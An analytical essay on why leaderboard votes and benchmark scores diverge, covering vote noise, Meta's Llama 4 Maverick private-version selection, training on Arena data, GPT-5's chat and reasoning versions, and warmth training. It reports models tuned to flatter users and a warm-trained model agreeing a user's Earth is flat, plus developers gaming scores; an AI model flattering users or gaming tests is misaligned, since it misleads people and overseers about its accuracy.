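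A knowledge test by Artificial Analysis shows how a higher score can leave users no better off. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 72.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 18 more correct answers and about 18 more wrong ones. A voter who checked every answer might reasonably be indifferent between the two models. They were also level on the test's combined index, which penalises wrong answers.

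It is harder to establish how often voters choose a wrong answer over a right one. Surge AI reports that it examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they stop trusting the votes of unpaid volunteers. Its article does not mention this interest or explain how Surge selected the votes, who reviewed them or whether a tie counted as a disagreement.

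Surge gives two examples. In one, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the voter could have caught the mistake with simple arithmetic. People do vote for answers with plain errors, but two examples are too few to show how often.

The 52% figure is also hard to believe as a general rate. If every vote were a choice between two answers, a person voting by coin toss would disagree with Surge half the time. Votes that bad could not have agreed well with expert raters, but Chiang and colleagues found that votes on the models of 2023 did. Disagreement is probably more common when people compare today's leading models, whose answers are closer in quality, but two careful experts would disagree more often about those too.

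### When people can see the work run

In the same week of November, the ten highest ratings for front-end development ranged from 1822 to 1745. That 77-point span, compared with 26 for text, would give the first model 61% of the votes against the tenth. According to Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, voters ask for an app or a website and try both working versions before choosing. They can therefore see whether a button works instead of guessing from the code.

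Arena voters were nearly indifferent between two Claude models in text but clearly preferred one of them in front-end development. In the week of 5 to 11 October, according to IT之家, Opus 5.5 led Fable 5.1 by 6 points in text and by 69 in front-end development. Those leads correspond to 51% and 60% of the votes. Opus 5.5 ran at a higher effort setting for the front-end ranking, which may account for part of the difference. Similarly, when Fable 5 debuted in June, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded it 98 points ahead of the next model in Arena's code ranking and 6 points ahead in text.

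Coding questions don't seem to separate models better than other questions do unless someone runs the result. Most voters seem to learn rather little from reading two blocks of code in a chat. In IT之家's October figures, the top ten models spanned only 22 points in the coding ranking, compared with 139 in the front-end ranking. The coding ranking probably covers the coding part of the text votes, since each model has roughly a quarter as many votes in it as in the text ranking.

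Fable 5.2 improves most on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, in longer work. Both have a text rating of 1502, but in Arena's agent ranking, which draws on people's real working sessions, Fable 5.2 has a net improvement of 27.44% and Fable 5.1 has 13.15%, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points. On 22 November, Fable 5.2 also ranked first in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers agents' coding work, 107 points above the runner-up.

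This fits the judge-limit explanation, but another possible cause is that the models differ more in building websites than in answering questions. Voters with perfect judgement would then produce the same pattern. People voting on a website also see how it looks, and might well choose an attractive online shop with a faulty checkout. The comparison does rule out the idea that Arena's users can't tell one Claude model from the next.

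### How much chance would explain

The statistical explanation also predicts how often a leader on tests should disappoint voters. Keep the correlation of 0.7 from the earlier example, with both measures again in standard deviations from the average model. (The figure is an assumption, although *RSI Arena* measured such a correlation for ten models.) Then:

human rating = 0.7 × test score + everything else

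"Everything else" stands for tone, luck and anything else that affects votes but not test scores. It has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71. The model in that example scored 2 on tests and had an expected human rating of 1.4. If "everything else" follows a bell curve, the model's actual rating will be below 0.7 about one time in six, because 0.7 is almost exactly one standard deviation below 1.4.

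Tests predict votes less well when one looks only at the leaders, whose test scores are close together. Statisticians call this range restriction. Among all models, differences in test scores account for 0.49 of the variance in human ratings (0.7 squared), and everything else accounts for 0.51. Now take only the leading models, and suppose their test scores have 30% of the full spread. The part of the variance that comes from test scores shrinks to 0.49 × 0.3², or 0.044. The other part stays at 0.51, because tone and luck vary as much among leaders as among other models. The correlation among the leaders is then:

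√(0.044 / (0.044 + 0.51)) ≈ 0.28

With a correlation of 0.7, the model that scores higher on tests also has the higher human rating in about 75% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.28, that falls to about 59%, which isn't much better than chance. The two rankings are therefore likely to disagree often within the top ten, even if tests predict votes well across all models.

A single flat result for Claude is therefore unsurprising. Suppose Fable 5 is half a standard deviation better than Opus 4.6 on tests. Its expected lead in human ratings is 0.35 standard deviations, but the difference between the two models' "everything else" parts has a standard deviation of about 1. Fable 5 would then fail to beat Opus 4.6 in human ratings about 36% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since two Claude models are likely to share much of their tone and habits.

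Chance is a weaker explanation for the whole year. It can raise a rating as easily as lower it, so a series of improvements in test scores should eventually show in the votes. The drop to 1482 for Opus 4.8 suggests that a 20-point swing between neighbouring models is not unusual, but by November Claude's rating had not risen overall after several releases.

Exact places in the ranking deserve even less explanation, because a few votes can change them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues from MIT and IBM looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the two versions of GPT-4 in first and second place.

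The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and recalculates the ratings to confirm the change. In both removed votes, one GPT-4 version lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley-Terry ratings because a result moves a rating in proportion to how unexpected it is. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have mis-clicked or not been paying attention.

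| Data, with people as judges except for basketball | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But it also has only six models, and the leader may simply have been further ahead. The basketball figure shows that a small number of results can change first place even when nobody doubts any of them.

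These are worst cases, because the method searches for the most damaging votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change anything. The study also gives no reason to doubt larger differences. By the Bradley-Terry formula, removing one surprising defeat from Fable 5.2's 5,842 votes would raise its rating by about a tenth of a point, so raising it by 25 points would take more than 200 such removals. The seven-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon is too small to support conclusions that depend on which of them is first.

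### What remains unexplained

Google's lead suggests that Arena's text voters can still notice differences between models. Gemini 4 Argon is 18 points ahead of Fable 5.2 with nearly 29,000 votes, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Style control should already have removed the effects of length and formatting. Factual accuracy probably doesn't explain the gap either, because when Arena gave accuracy more weight in July, earlier Gemini models tended to lose ground or stay level, as Claude did. Voters may like the tone of Gemini's answers, or Google may have chosen versions that did well in private testing on Arena.

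It is also unclear whether people with hard questions notice Fable 5.2's progress, because IT之家's weekly figures don't separate expert questions from the rest. If Fable 5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 100 points on expert questions, easy questions would explain most of its flat overall rating. If the two models were level on expert questions too, the next step would be to give the same pairs of answers to specialists with time to check them. If the specialists preferred Fable 5.2, that would mean ordinary voters had been missing its improvement, while an even split would mean the improvement is probably in work that people seldom bring to a chat window, such as the long agent sessions in which Fable 5.2 did so well.

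## Llama 4 Maverick: choosing models by their scores

We can only guess whether Google chose its Gemini versions by their Arena results, but the evidence about Meta is much better. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena rating of 1417, enough for second place. But the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. When Arena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

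The released version was a respectable model for its time. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Artificial Analysis first gave it 49 points on its Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four points behind DeepSeek V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked when it was released. That rank is only roughly comparable with its 32nd place on Arena's list, because the lists contain different models and, as The Decoder notes, very little separated many of the models on Arena's. Still, the released version seems to have done somewhat better in tests than in votes, while the other version did extremely well in votes.

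### How the answers differed

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces software for measuring the personality of language models, compared the two versions trait by trait. Its scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near 1 means the Arena version showed much more of the trait.

| Trait | Arena version compared with released version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
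| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 |
| Friendlier | 0.92 |
| Follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

If a user asked how long to boil an egg, the released version might answer in two sentences. The Arena version would be more likely to praise the question and then write a page with bold type and emojis.

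Expert users did not necessarily share the voters' taste. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert called the Arena version's character juvenile but described the released version as quite smart, with a reasonable tone. Goedecke offers a possible explanation in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* Someone who asks a question only to compare two answers may be swayed by the long, friendly one, while someone debugging a program will return to whichever model fixes it fastest. He also thinks voters often can't judge the content. When he asked Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India, he got two detailed answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he couldn't tell which was better.

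Meta's models had already done better in votes than in tests a year earlier. *VibeCheck* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B had preference scores similar to those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both scored higher on traditional tests. Llama's answers were funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics, all of which correlated with winning votes.

In April 2025, Arena did not yet apply style control, its adjustment for length and formatting, by default. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain part of its success. The adjustment did not cover enthusiasm, compliments or friendliness, so fifth place probably still overstated the quality of its content. The released version's 32nd place probably comes from the unadjusted list, so the 27-place gap between fifth and 32nd can't simply be attributed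 to tone.

### What Arena and Meta said

Arena said in a statement on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers, and said it was updating its policies.

Meta responded that it tries out all sorts of versions and had optimised this one for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. heise adds that Arena did not specifically forbid custom versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Readers could not tell from the label that the rating was little guide to the model they could download.

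Some people also accused Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, flatly denied this and blamed the uneven quality that users reported on early problems at the services running the model. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta itself later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. Both accounts are compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a developer can do these things without training on test questions.

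### Three chances to select

A developer can choose training data and tasks because they raise a score, choose the finished version that scored best, or choose which scores to publish. Meta seems to have done all three with Maverick.

The choice of training changes the model itself. If Arena's description is right, Meta trained the experimental version towards human preference, and voters did prefer it. Their votes were genuine, and the rating fairly measured how much they liked that version's answers.

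*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later choice, between finished versions of a model. A developer typically ends up with several, each a little better at different tasks, and has to settle on one. A clear lead on a ranking like Arena's can decide which one it picks, though that lead may be due to luck rather than quality.

Choosing which scores to publish changes what readers believe about a model without improving the model. A developer that releases one model normally has to accept its weak results along with its strong ones, but if it can use a different version for each test, it can report the best result every time. Readers will then assume that a single model has all those strengths, although no such model is available to download.

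### Counting the private versions

Singh and colleagues studied how often developers tested unreleased models on Arena. They assembled records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find the unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 private versions on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had 16 more in Arena's separate ranking for images, bringing its total to 43.

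Meta was preparing several Llama 4 models at once, so some of the 27 may not have been attempts at Maverick. Outsiders don't know their scores, so they can't tell whether Meta picked the highest. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on Arena. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing a Cohere model to voters less often than they expected.

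Arena said in its defence that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because the developer still sees all the private scores and chooses which version to release. He wanted the site to show how many versions a developer had tried and how each had scored. The experimental Maverick was also an exception to Arena's rule, since it held second place although it had not been released to the public.

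### The best of 27

Suppose Meta had 27 versions that voters liked equally well, and Arena measured each rating with a standard error of 10 points. (Statisticians use the standard error for the typical size of a chance error. A 95% margin is about twice as large.) One version's rating will come out at least 20 points too high only about 2.3% of the time. The chance that this happens to none of the 27 is:

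(1 − 0.023)²⁷ ≈ 0.53

There is a 47% chance that at least one of the 27 versions is rated 20 or more points too high. On average, the best of 27 such ratings is 2.0 standard errors too high, which is 20 points here. The average excess would be 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten, and 22 with fifty, so most of the advantage comes from the first few versions.

A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between them. That small lead separated first place from fifth on Arena's text list in late November 2026.

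Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site in March 2025 by submitting the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between those.

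LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. But a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise, and submitting the same model twice was meant to show this. The different versions were 38 points apart, about twice the standard error of their difference, so some of that gap was probably real.

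The two sides disagree more seriously about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues simulated versions with an average rating of 1200, but their results are inconsistent. In a summary box they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while in the text they report about 50 points from 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Both are far above the error in a typical Arena rating. LMArena says that the original plot used an arbitrary spread and was unrelated to actual scores on the site. Its own estimate of the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

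LMArena's figure of 11 points agrees well with the calculation above. The best of 50 scores is about 2.25 standard errors too high, so 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, half of the 10 assumed for Meta's versions. Whether 5 or 10 is closer to the true value for Meta depends on how many votes each private version received.

LMArena also points out that new votes reduce the advantage. If a version is rated 20 points too high after 2,000 private votes and then gets 2,000 new ones, its combined rating will be about 10 points too high. After 18,000 new votes, the error would be only 2 points. In its response to the study, LMArena said that scores would stay preliminary until a model had received 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. That would remove about half the error in this example.

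LMArena also defends private testing on the grounds that it benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. It can do that and still inflate the winning version's score. If the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error is also 10, the best-scoring version will appear about 28 points better than the average version but will really be about 14 points better. Choosing that version is sensible, but the score the developer announces will be about 14 points too high.

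None of this fully explains Maverick's fall. Chance errors in the votes wouldn't cause the consistent differences in length, tone and formatting, such as the use of emojis. Meta's training towards human preference probably mattered more than luck in choosing between versions.

### Practising for the voters

A developer that tests models on Arena also learns what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% when it had one version on the site to 19.4% when it had three.

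Arena's users repeat questions more than one might expect, even though the site is supposed to be hard to prepare for because they keep asking new ones. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, and about 9% reappeared in the same or very similar form. Suppose 9% of a month's questions are familiar, and a model that has practised on them wins 65% of the votes on those questions and 50% on the rest. Its overall share is 51.4%, a lead of about 9 rating points. Repeated questions alone therefore can't raise a model's score much, and the larger benefit would have to come from learning what sort of answer the site's users like.

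To measure that benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. They then used GPT-4o to choose between each copy's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
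|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard score rose by 112% in relative terms, while knowledge scores stayed level or fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by a language model, so the result can't establish how people would vote. Training on Arena conversations may also make a model better at answering people in general. Multiple-choice questions would not reveal that improvement, so the experiment doesn't prove that the training helped only on Arena. It does show that a modest change in the training data can greatly raise one score while barely changing another.

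### The same temptations with objective tests

The calculation for 27 versions also applies to objective tests. If a model gets 70% of 500 questions right, chance in the selection of questions gives its score a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then score about 4 points too high. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because versions of one model mostly get the same questions right. But it can last longer on a fixed test than on Arena, which keeps collecting new votes, because a version that was lucky with the test's questions keeps its inflated score until someone writes new ones.

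Small details of marking can affect scores more than luck does. Artificial Analysis at first did not accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, the index score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose by one point. A developer who knew what the marking program accepted could have gained those seven points by training Scout to phrase its answers differently, without adding to its knowledge.

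It also matters which tests a company reports. Meta advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens of text and Maverick 1 million, but according to Lambert, the only results it published for such long inputs were from a test of finding a planted item in the text. Fiction.live tests whether a model understands a long story, including what each character knows. With 120,000 tokens, Maverick scored 28.1% and Scout 15.6%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. These results fit the partial-test explanation as well as the selection of tests, since finding a planted item is only one part of reading.

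In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, suggested that a model's scores can overstate its usefulness even when nobody copies test questions or intends to deceive. He thought that teams want a new model to do well on closely watched tests on its release day, so they design reinforcement-learning tasks with those tests in mind. The model then gets more practice at work that resembles the tests than at other work.

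Sutskever's suggestion is different from contamination, which means that test questions or their answers have got into the training data. New questions can expose contamination, but they can't expose the practice he describes:

| Reason for the high score | Result on new questions of the same kind | Result on other work |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the test questions in training | Lower | Lower |
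| The developer picked a lucky version | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| The model practised similar tasks | Still high | Lower |
| The model became more capable in general | Still high | High |

There is little direct evidence for Sutskever's account, partly because companies rarely publish their training tasks. The Cohere experiment showed on a small scale that this kind of training can work, although it used imitation of examples instead of reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores, though doing so is expensive, than anyone knows how to create meaningful tests at the frontier. If so, a developer could do what Sutskever suspects, and would find it easier than working out what else users need. This makes his account plausible but doesn't show how much of any model's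 score it explains.

### Gains on problems nobody had seen

The models with the largest recent gains must have become much better at something, because neither selecting versions on known questions nor memorising answers can explain those gains. Claude's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose by more than 75 percentage points, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of those problems unpublished. Even on a test of only 50 questions, picking the luckiest of 27 versions would raise the expected score by at most about 14 percentage points. Memorised answers don't help with problems that were never in the training data, or with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, at which GPT-6.2 Astra did so well.

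Sutskever's claim is about work that doesn't look like a test, such as guessing what a colleague meant by a vague request. Scores on hidden mathematics problems have little bearing on that kind of work, so he could accept that a model that has practised on thousands of hard mathematics problems will do better on hidden ones and be more useful to mathematicians, as some of Astra's happiest users found.

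His idea is harder to separate from the checkable-task explanation, because test writers also prefer tasks that a program can mark. One could look at work that is easy to check but that no famous test covers, perhaps drawing up a hospital's staff rota. A program can confirm that every shift has a nurse and nobody works two nights running. If new models improve at rotas as fast as at competition mathematics, developers are training on checkable tasks in general. If they improve much more slowly at rotas, the published tests are probably shaping the training.

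Maverick got ahead in votes because Meta was watching votes. A developer that watches mathematics and coding scores in the same way should end up with a model that leads the tests and disappoints people. Because selection can produce a gap in either direction, it could be used to explain almost any ranking, so the explanation needs some evidence, apart from the gap itself, of what the developer was watching. For Maverick, that evidence is Arena's description of a customised model, the 27 private versions and LeCun's admission. For Astra, it is so far only the list of test results that OpenAI chose to advertise, which is much weaker evidence about how OpenAI trained the model or picked the version it released.

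## GPT-5's chat and reasoning versions: tone and format

OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5 that anyone can compare, whereas Meta never released the version of Maverick that voters liked. GPT-5 Chat, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT, answers without long reasoning. The version called GPT-5 is a reasoning model that OpenAI tuned for coding tools and agents, and it did very well on tests. In ordinary conversation, people much prefer GPT-5 Chat. On 4 March 2026, it ranked 8th of the 26 models on SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's voting site, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort ranked 24th. GPT-5.2 Chat ranked first, and GPT-5.2 at medium effort ranked 11th.

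Perhaps people dislike the answers of models that reason at length. Showdown also ranks several Claude models with reasoning on and off, and comparing those rankings is one way to check.

### Votes in the middle of a conversation

Showdown's voters are there to use a chatbot rather than to test one. Scale, whose main business is labelling data, gives its contributors free access to leading models in a chat application. Voting is voluntary and unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

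The application occasionally offers a comparison during a conversation, which the user can skip before seeing any answers. If she accepts, her current model and a second model both answer her latest message, side by side and unnamed. She votes much as she would on Arena, and the conversation continues from the answer she chose. A user planning a holiday therefore judges two answers about her own holiday.

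Few of the questions are technical. When the site opened in September 2025, Scale AI classified 12.4% of them as coding and 4% as reasoning. Nearly nine in ten voters had a degree or were studying for one, so they are not a cross-section of the public. Most had voted only a few times.

Scale calculates ratings and ranks much as Arena does. Its style control adjusts for length and Markdown, the codes that a chat application turns into headings, lists and bold text. Unlike Arena's, it also adjusts for loading time, because voters can see which answer is slower to appear.

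Scale found that slower answers won more often, and it suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. The slower answers may instead have been better because the model had reasoned for longer. In that case, the adjustment for response time takes away points that a reasoning model deserved.

### Claude with and without thinking

A Claude model with extended thinking is the same model as the one without it, but it writes out its reasoning before answering. These are the ranks of both kinds on Showdown in March 2026, with OpenAI's pairs for comparison:

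| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 18 |

Thinking never moves a Claude model by more than two ranks. It lowers four of the five models slightly, but the adjustment for loading time may explain even that. In a ranking from November 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and its thinking version shared first place before style control was applied, and the thinking version fell to fourth afterward. Scale also found that thinking helped Claude on difficult questions, but these were too rare on the site to affect the ranking much.

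On Arena, versions of a model that reason more have ranked higher. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), the bank's copy of Arena's list for 8 April, has Claude Opus 4.6 first with thinking and second without. GPT-5.4 was 6th at high effort and 16th in the version listed without an effort setting. So reasoning itself does not seem to make people less likely to vote for a model.

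GPT-5 is a harder case, because Scale also tried it at three levels of effort. It published the results in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5 in November 2025:

| Model | Rank with style control | Rank without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 21 | 20 |

Scale concludes that people like GPT-5 less the more it reasons, with or without style control. The unadjusted ranks support this only weakly, since low and medium effort tie and high effort is only two places lower. The adjusted ranks are more spread out, possibly because the adjustment penalises waiting. In both columns, most of the drop is between GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5 at low effort, so the amount of reasoning can't be the main reason for the drop.

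Test scores, by contrast, rise with reasoning effort. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, observing that GPT-5 topped Artificial Analysis' ranking at high effort but fell below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort.

The other differences between OpenAI's two versions are a more promising explanation. Switching on Claude's thinking doesn't change the model's training, so the model probably keeps most of its habits of tone and layout. OpenAI prepared GPT-5 and GPT-5 Chat for different users, and a person who compares them is judging different ways of answering as well as different amounts of reasoning.

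Scale checked whether GPT-5 ranked low on Showdown because there were too few of the coding questions that OpenAI had tuned it for. It did no better on those, ranking 18th on coding questions and 17th on the rest at high reasoning effort. Yet in October 2025, GPT-5 at the same effort shared first place in LMArena's web development ranking, where people try the finished website. Showdown may have few questions that resemble the work GPT-5 is good at, but people may also have liked what it built more than how it talked about code.

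Scale then asked annotators to write questions specifically to compare GPT-5 with other models. Excluding ties, GPT-5 won about 35% of these votes on average, and only 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. It therefore did poorly even when people set out to compare models, not only when they voted while doing something else.

### An asterisk and missing Markdown

Scale's March 2026 list marks GPT-5 and two older OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with an asterisk, probably because they often answer in plain text. Scale had already reported that o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown when its software called them through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' programs use to reach the models. Scale showed voters the answers without reformatting them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says that GPT-5 also leaves out Markdown in the API by default, because some developers'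 applications can't display it. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *o3 / o4-mini Restore Markdown Formatting*, says this behavior began with the December 2024 version of o1.

Suppose someone asks which of three phones to buy. A model that uses Markdown can put the prices and battery lives in a table and its recommendation in bold. A model that avoids Markdown has to put the same facts in paragraphs, where they are harder to find, so its answer may deserve to rank lower even if it is just as accurate.

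Formatting affects rankings on Showdown. In September 2025, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth when Scale adjusted for Markdown alone. But GPT-5 at medium effort was still 19th after the full adjustment in November, which suggests that formatting explains only part of its low rank.

LMSYS's weights for Arena give a rough idea of how large that part might be. They add up to 0.074 for lists, headers and bold text together. If GPT-5's answers had less of all three by two standard deviations, the odds of its winning would be multiplied by:

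e^(−2 × 0.074) ≈ 0.86

A model otherwise equal to its rival would then win 46% of the votes. GPT-5 won 35% in Scale's experiment with annotators, so on the formula's logarithmic scale, formatting would account for about a quarter of its disadvantage. This estimate could easily be too low, because LMSYS's weights describe the effect of somewhat more or less formatting, and an answer with none may lose many more votes than the formula implies. The weights also come from different voters, in 2024.

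GPT-5.2 has no asterisk, so if the asterisk does mark plain text, its answers had normal formatting and still ranked ten places below those of its chat version. Professional writers also preferred the chat version in a writing test by Surge AI. They gave GPT-5.2 Chat a rating of 1029 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 990, a gap that corresponds to about 56% of the votes going to the chat version. Because these judges write for a living, a fondness for bullet points is unlikely to explain the result.

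OpenAI says that GPT-5 usually uses Markdown when instructed to. Scale could settle much of the question by adding that instruction, collecting only a few thousand new votes, and seeing how far GPT-5 rises in the ranking.

### The complaints about GPT-5

Before GPT-5, human preference for OpenAI's first reasoning model also varied by subject. In September 2024, for OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, human trainers compared unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended questions. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that GPT-4o won in personal writing. People evidently prefer a reasoning model when reasoning improves the answer, and reasoning may add little to something like a birthday message to a friend.

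When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. People had several reasons to be upset, so the backlash was not simply a judgement of GPT-5's quality.

Some users had talked to GPT-4o every day for months. They knew how it would respond, and some thought of it as a friend. Losing it mattered to them, but their attachment doesn't show which model gives a new user better answers.

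Others complained about quality. ChatGPT now chose automatically between a strong reasoning model and weaker, faster ones. Mollick pointed out that a user who asked "GPT-5" a question might get one of the best models available or one of the worst, and that the model might change within a single conversation. Someone who got a weaker one could fairly call GPT-5 a disappointment even if they had no fondness for GPT-4o.

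OpenAI also aimed to make GPT-5 less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's early measurements of the chat model in real use, in which sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Users who were used to having their ideas praised might well find the new model cold.

Blind votes help to separate attachment from quality, because voters don't know which model wrote each answer. GPT-5 Chat led Showdown in September 2025, weeks after the protests, although GPT-4o was not in that ranking. Both models were in LMArena's October ranking for questions about images, where a March version of GPT-4o scored 1234 and GPT-5 Chat scored 1212. At that gap, voters would choose GPT-4o over GPT-5 Chat about 53% of the time.

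People who couldn't see which model had answered slightly preferred GPT-4o's answers, at least when they asked about images. That preference was much too slight to explain the protests, which probably owed more to attachment, the automatic switching, or a minority with very strong feelings. Blind voting also doesn't fully remove the effect of familiarity, since a regular user of GPT-4o may recognise its tone, or like it without recognising it.

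OpenAI later adjusted the tone. In November 2025 it described GPT-5.1 Instant as "more conversational than our earlier chat model" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*). The later GPT-5.2 Chat took first place on Showdown, but too much else changed between these models to attribute this to the friendlier tone.

### Training models to be warm

If people vote for warmth, a developer might try to make a model warmer without changing anything else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this is possible. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal wording and reassurance, while trying to keep the content the same. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models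 to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports a training set of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 message pairs.

They then trained five models to imitate the warm replies: Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. Each original model and its warm copy answered questions on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human marking.

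The warm copies made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user was feeling down or believed a wrong answer. On average, the warm copies' error rates exceeded the originals' by these amounts:

| What the user wrote | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
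| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says she is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model tells her it is a sphere, while the warm copy sympathises and agrees with her. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise the increase as 10 to 30 points. This must describe particular models and conditions, since most of the averages are at the bottom of that range or below it.

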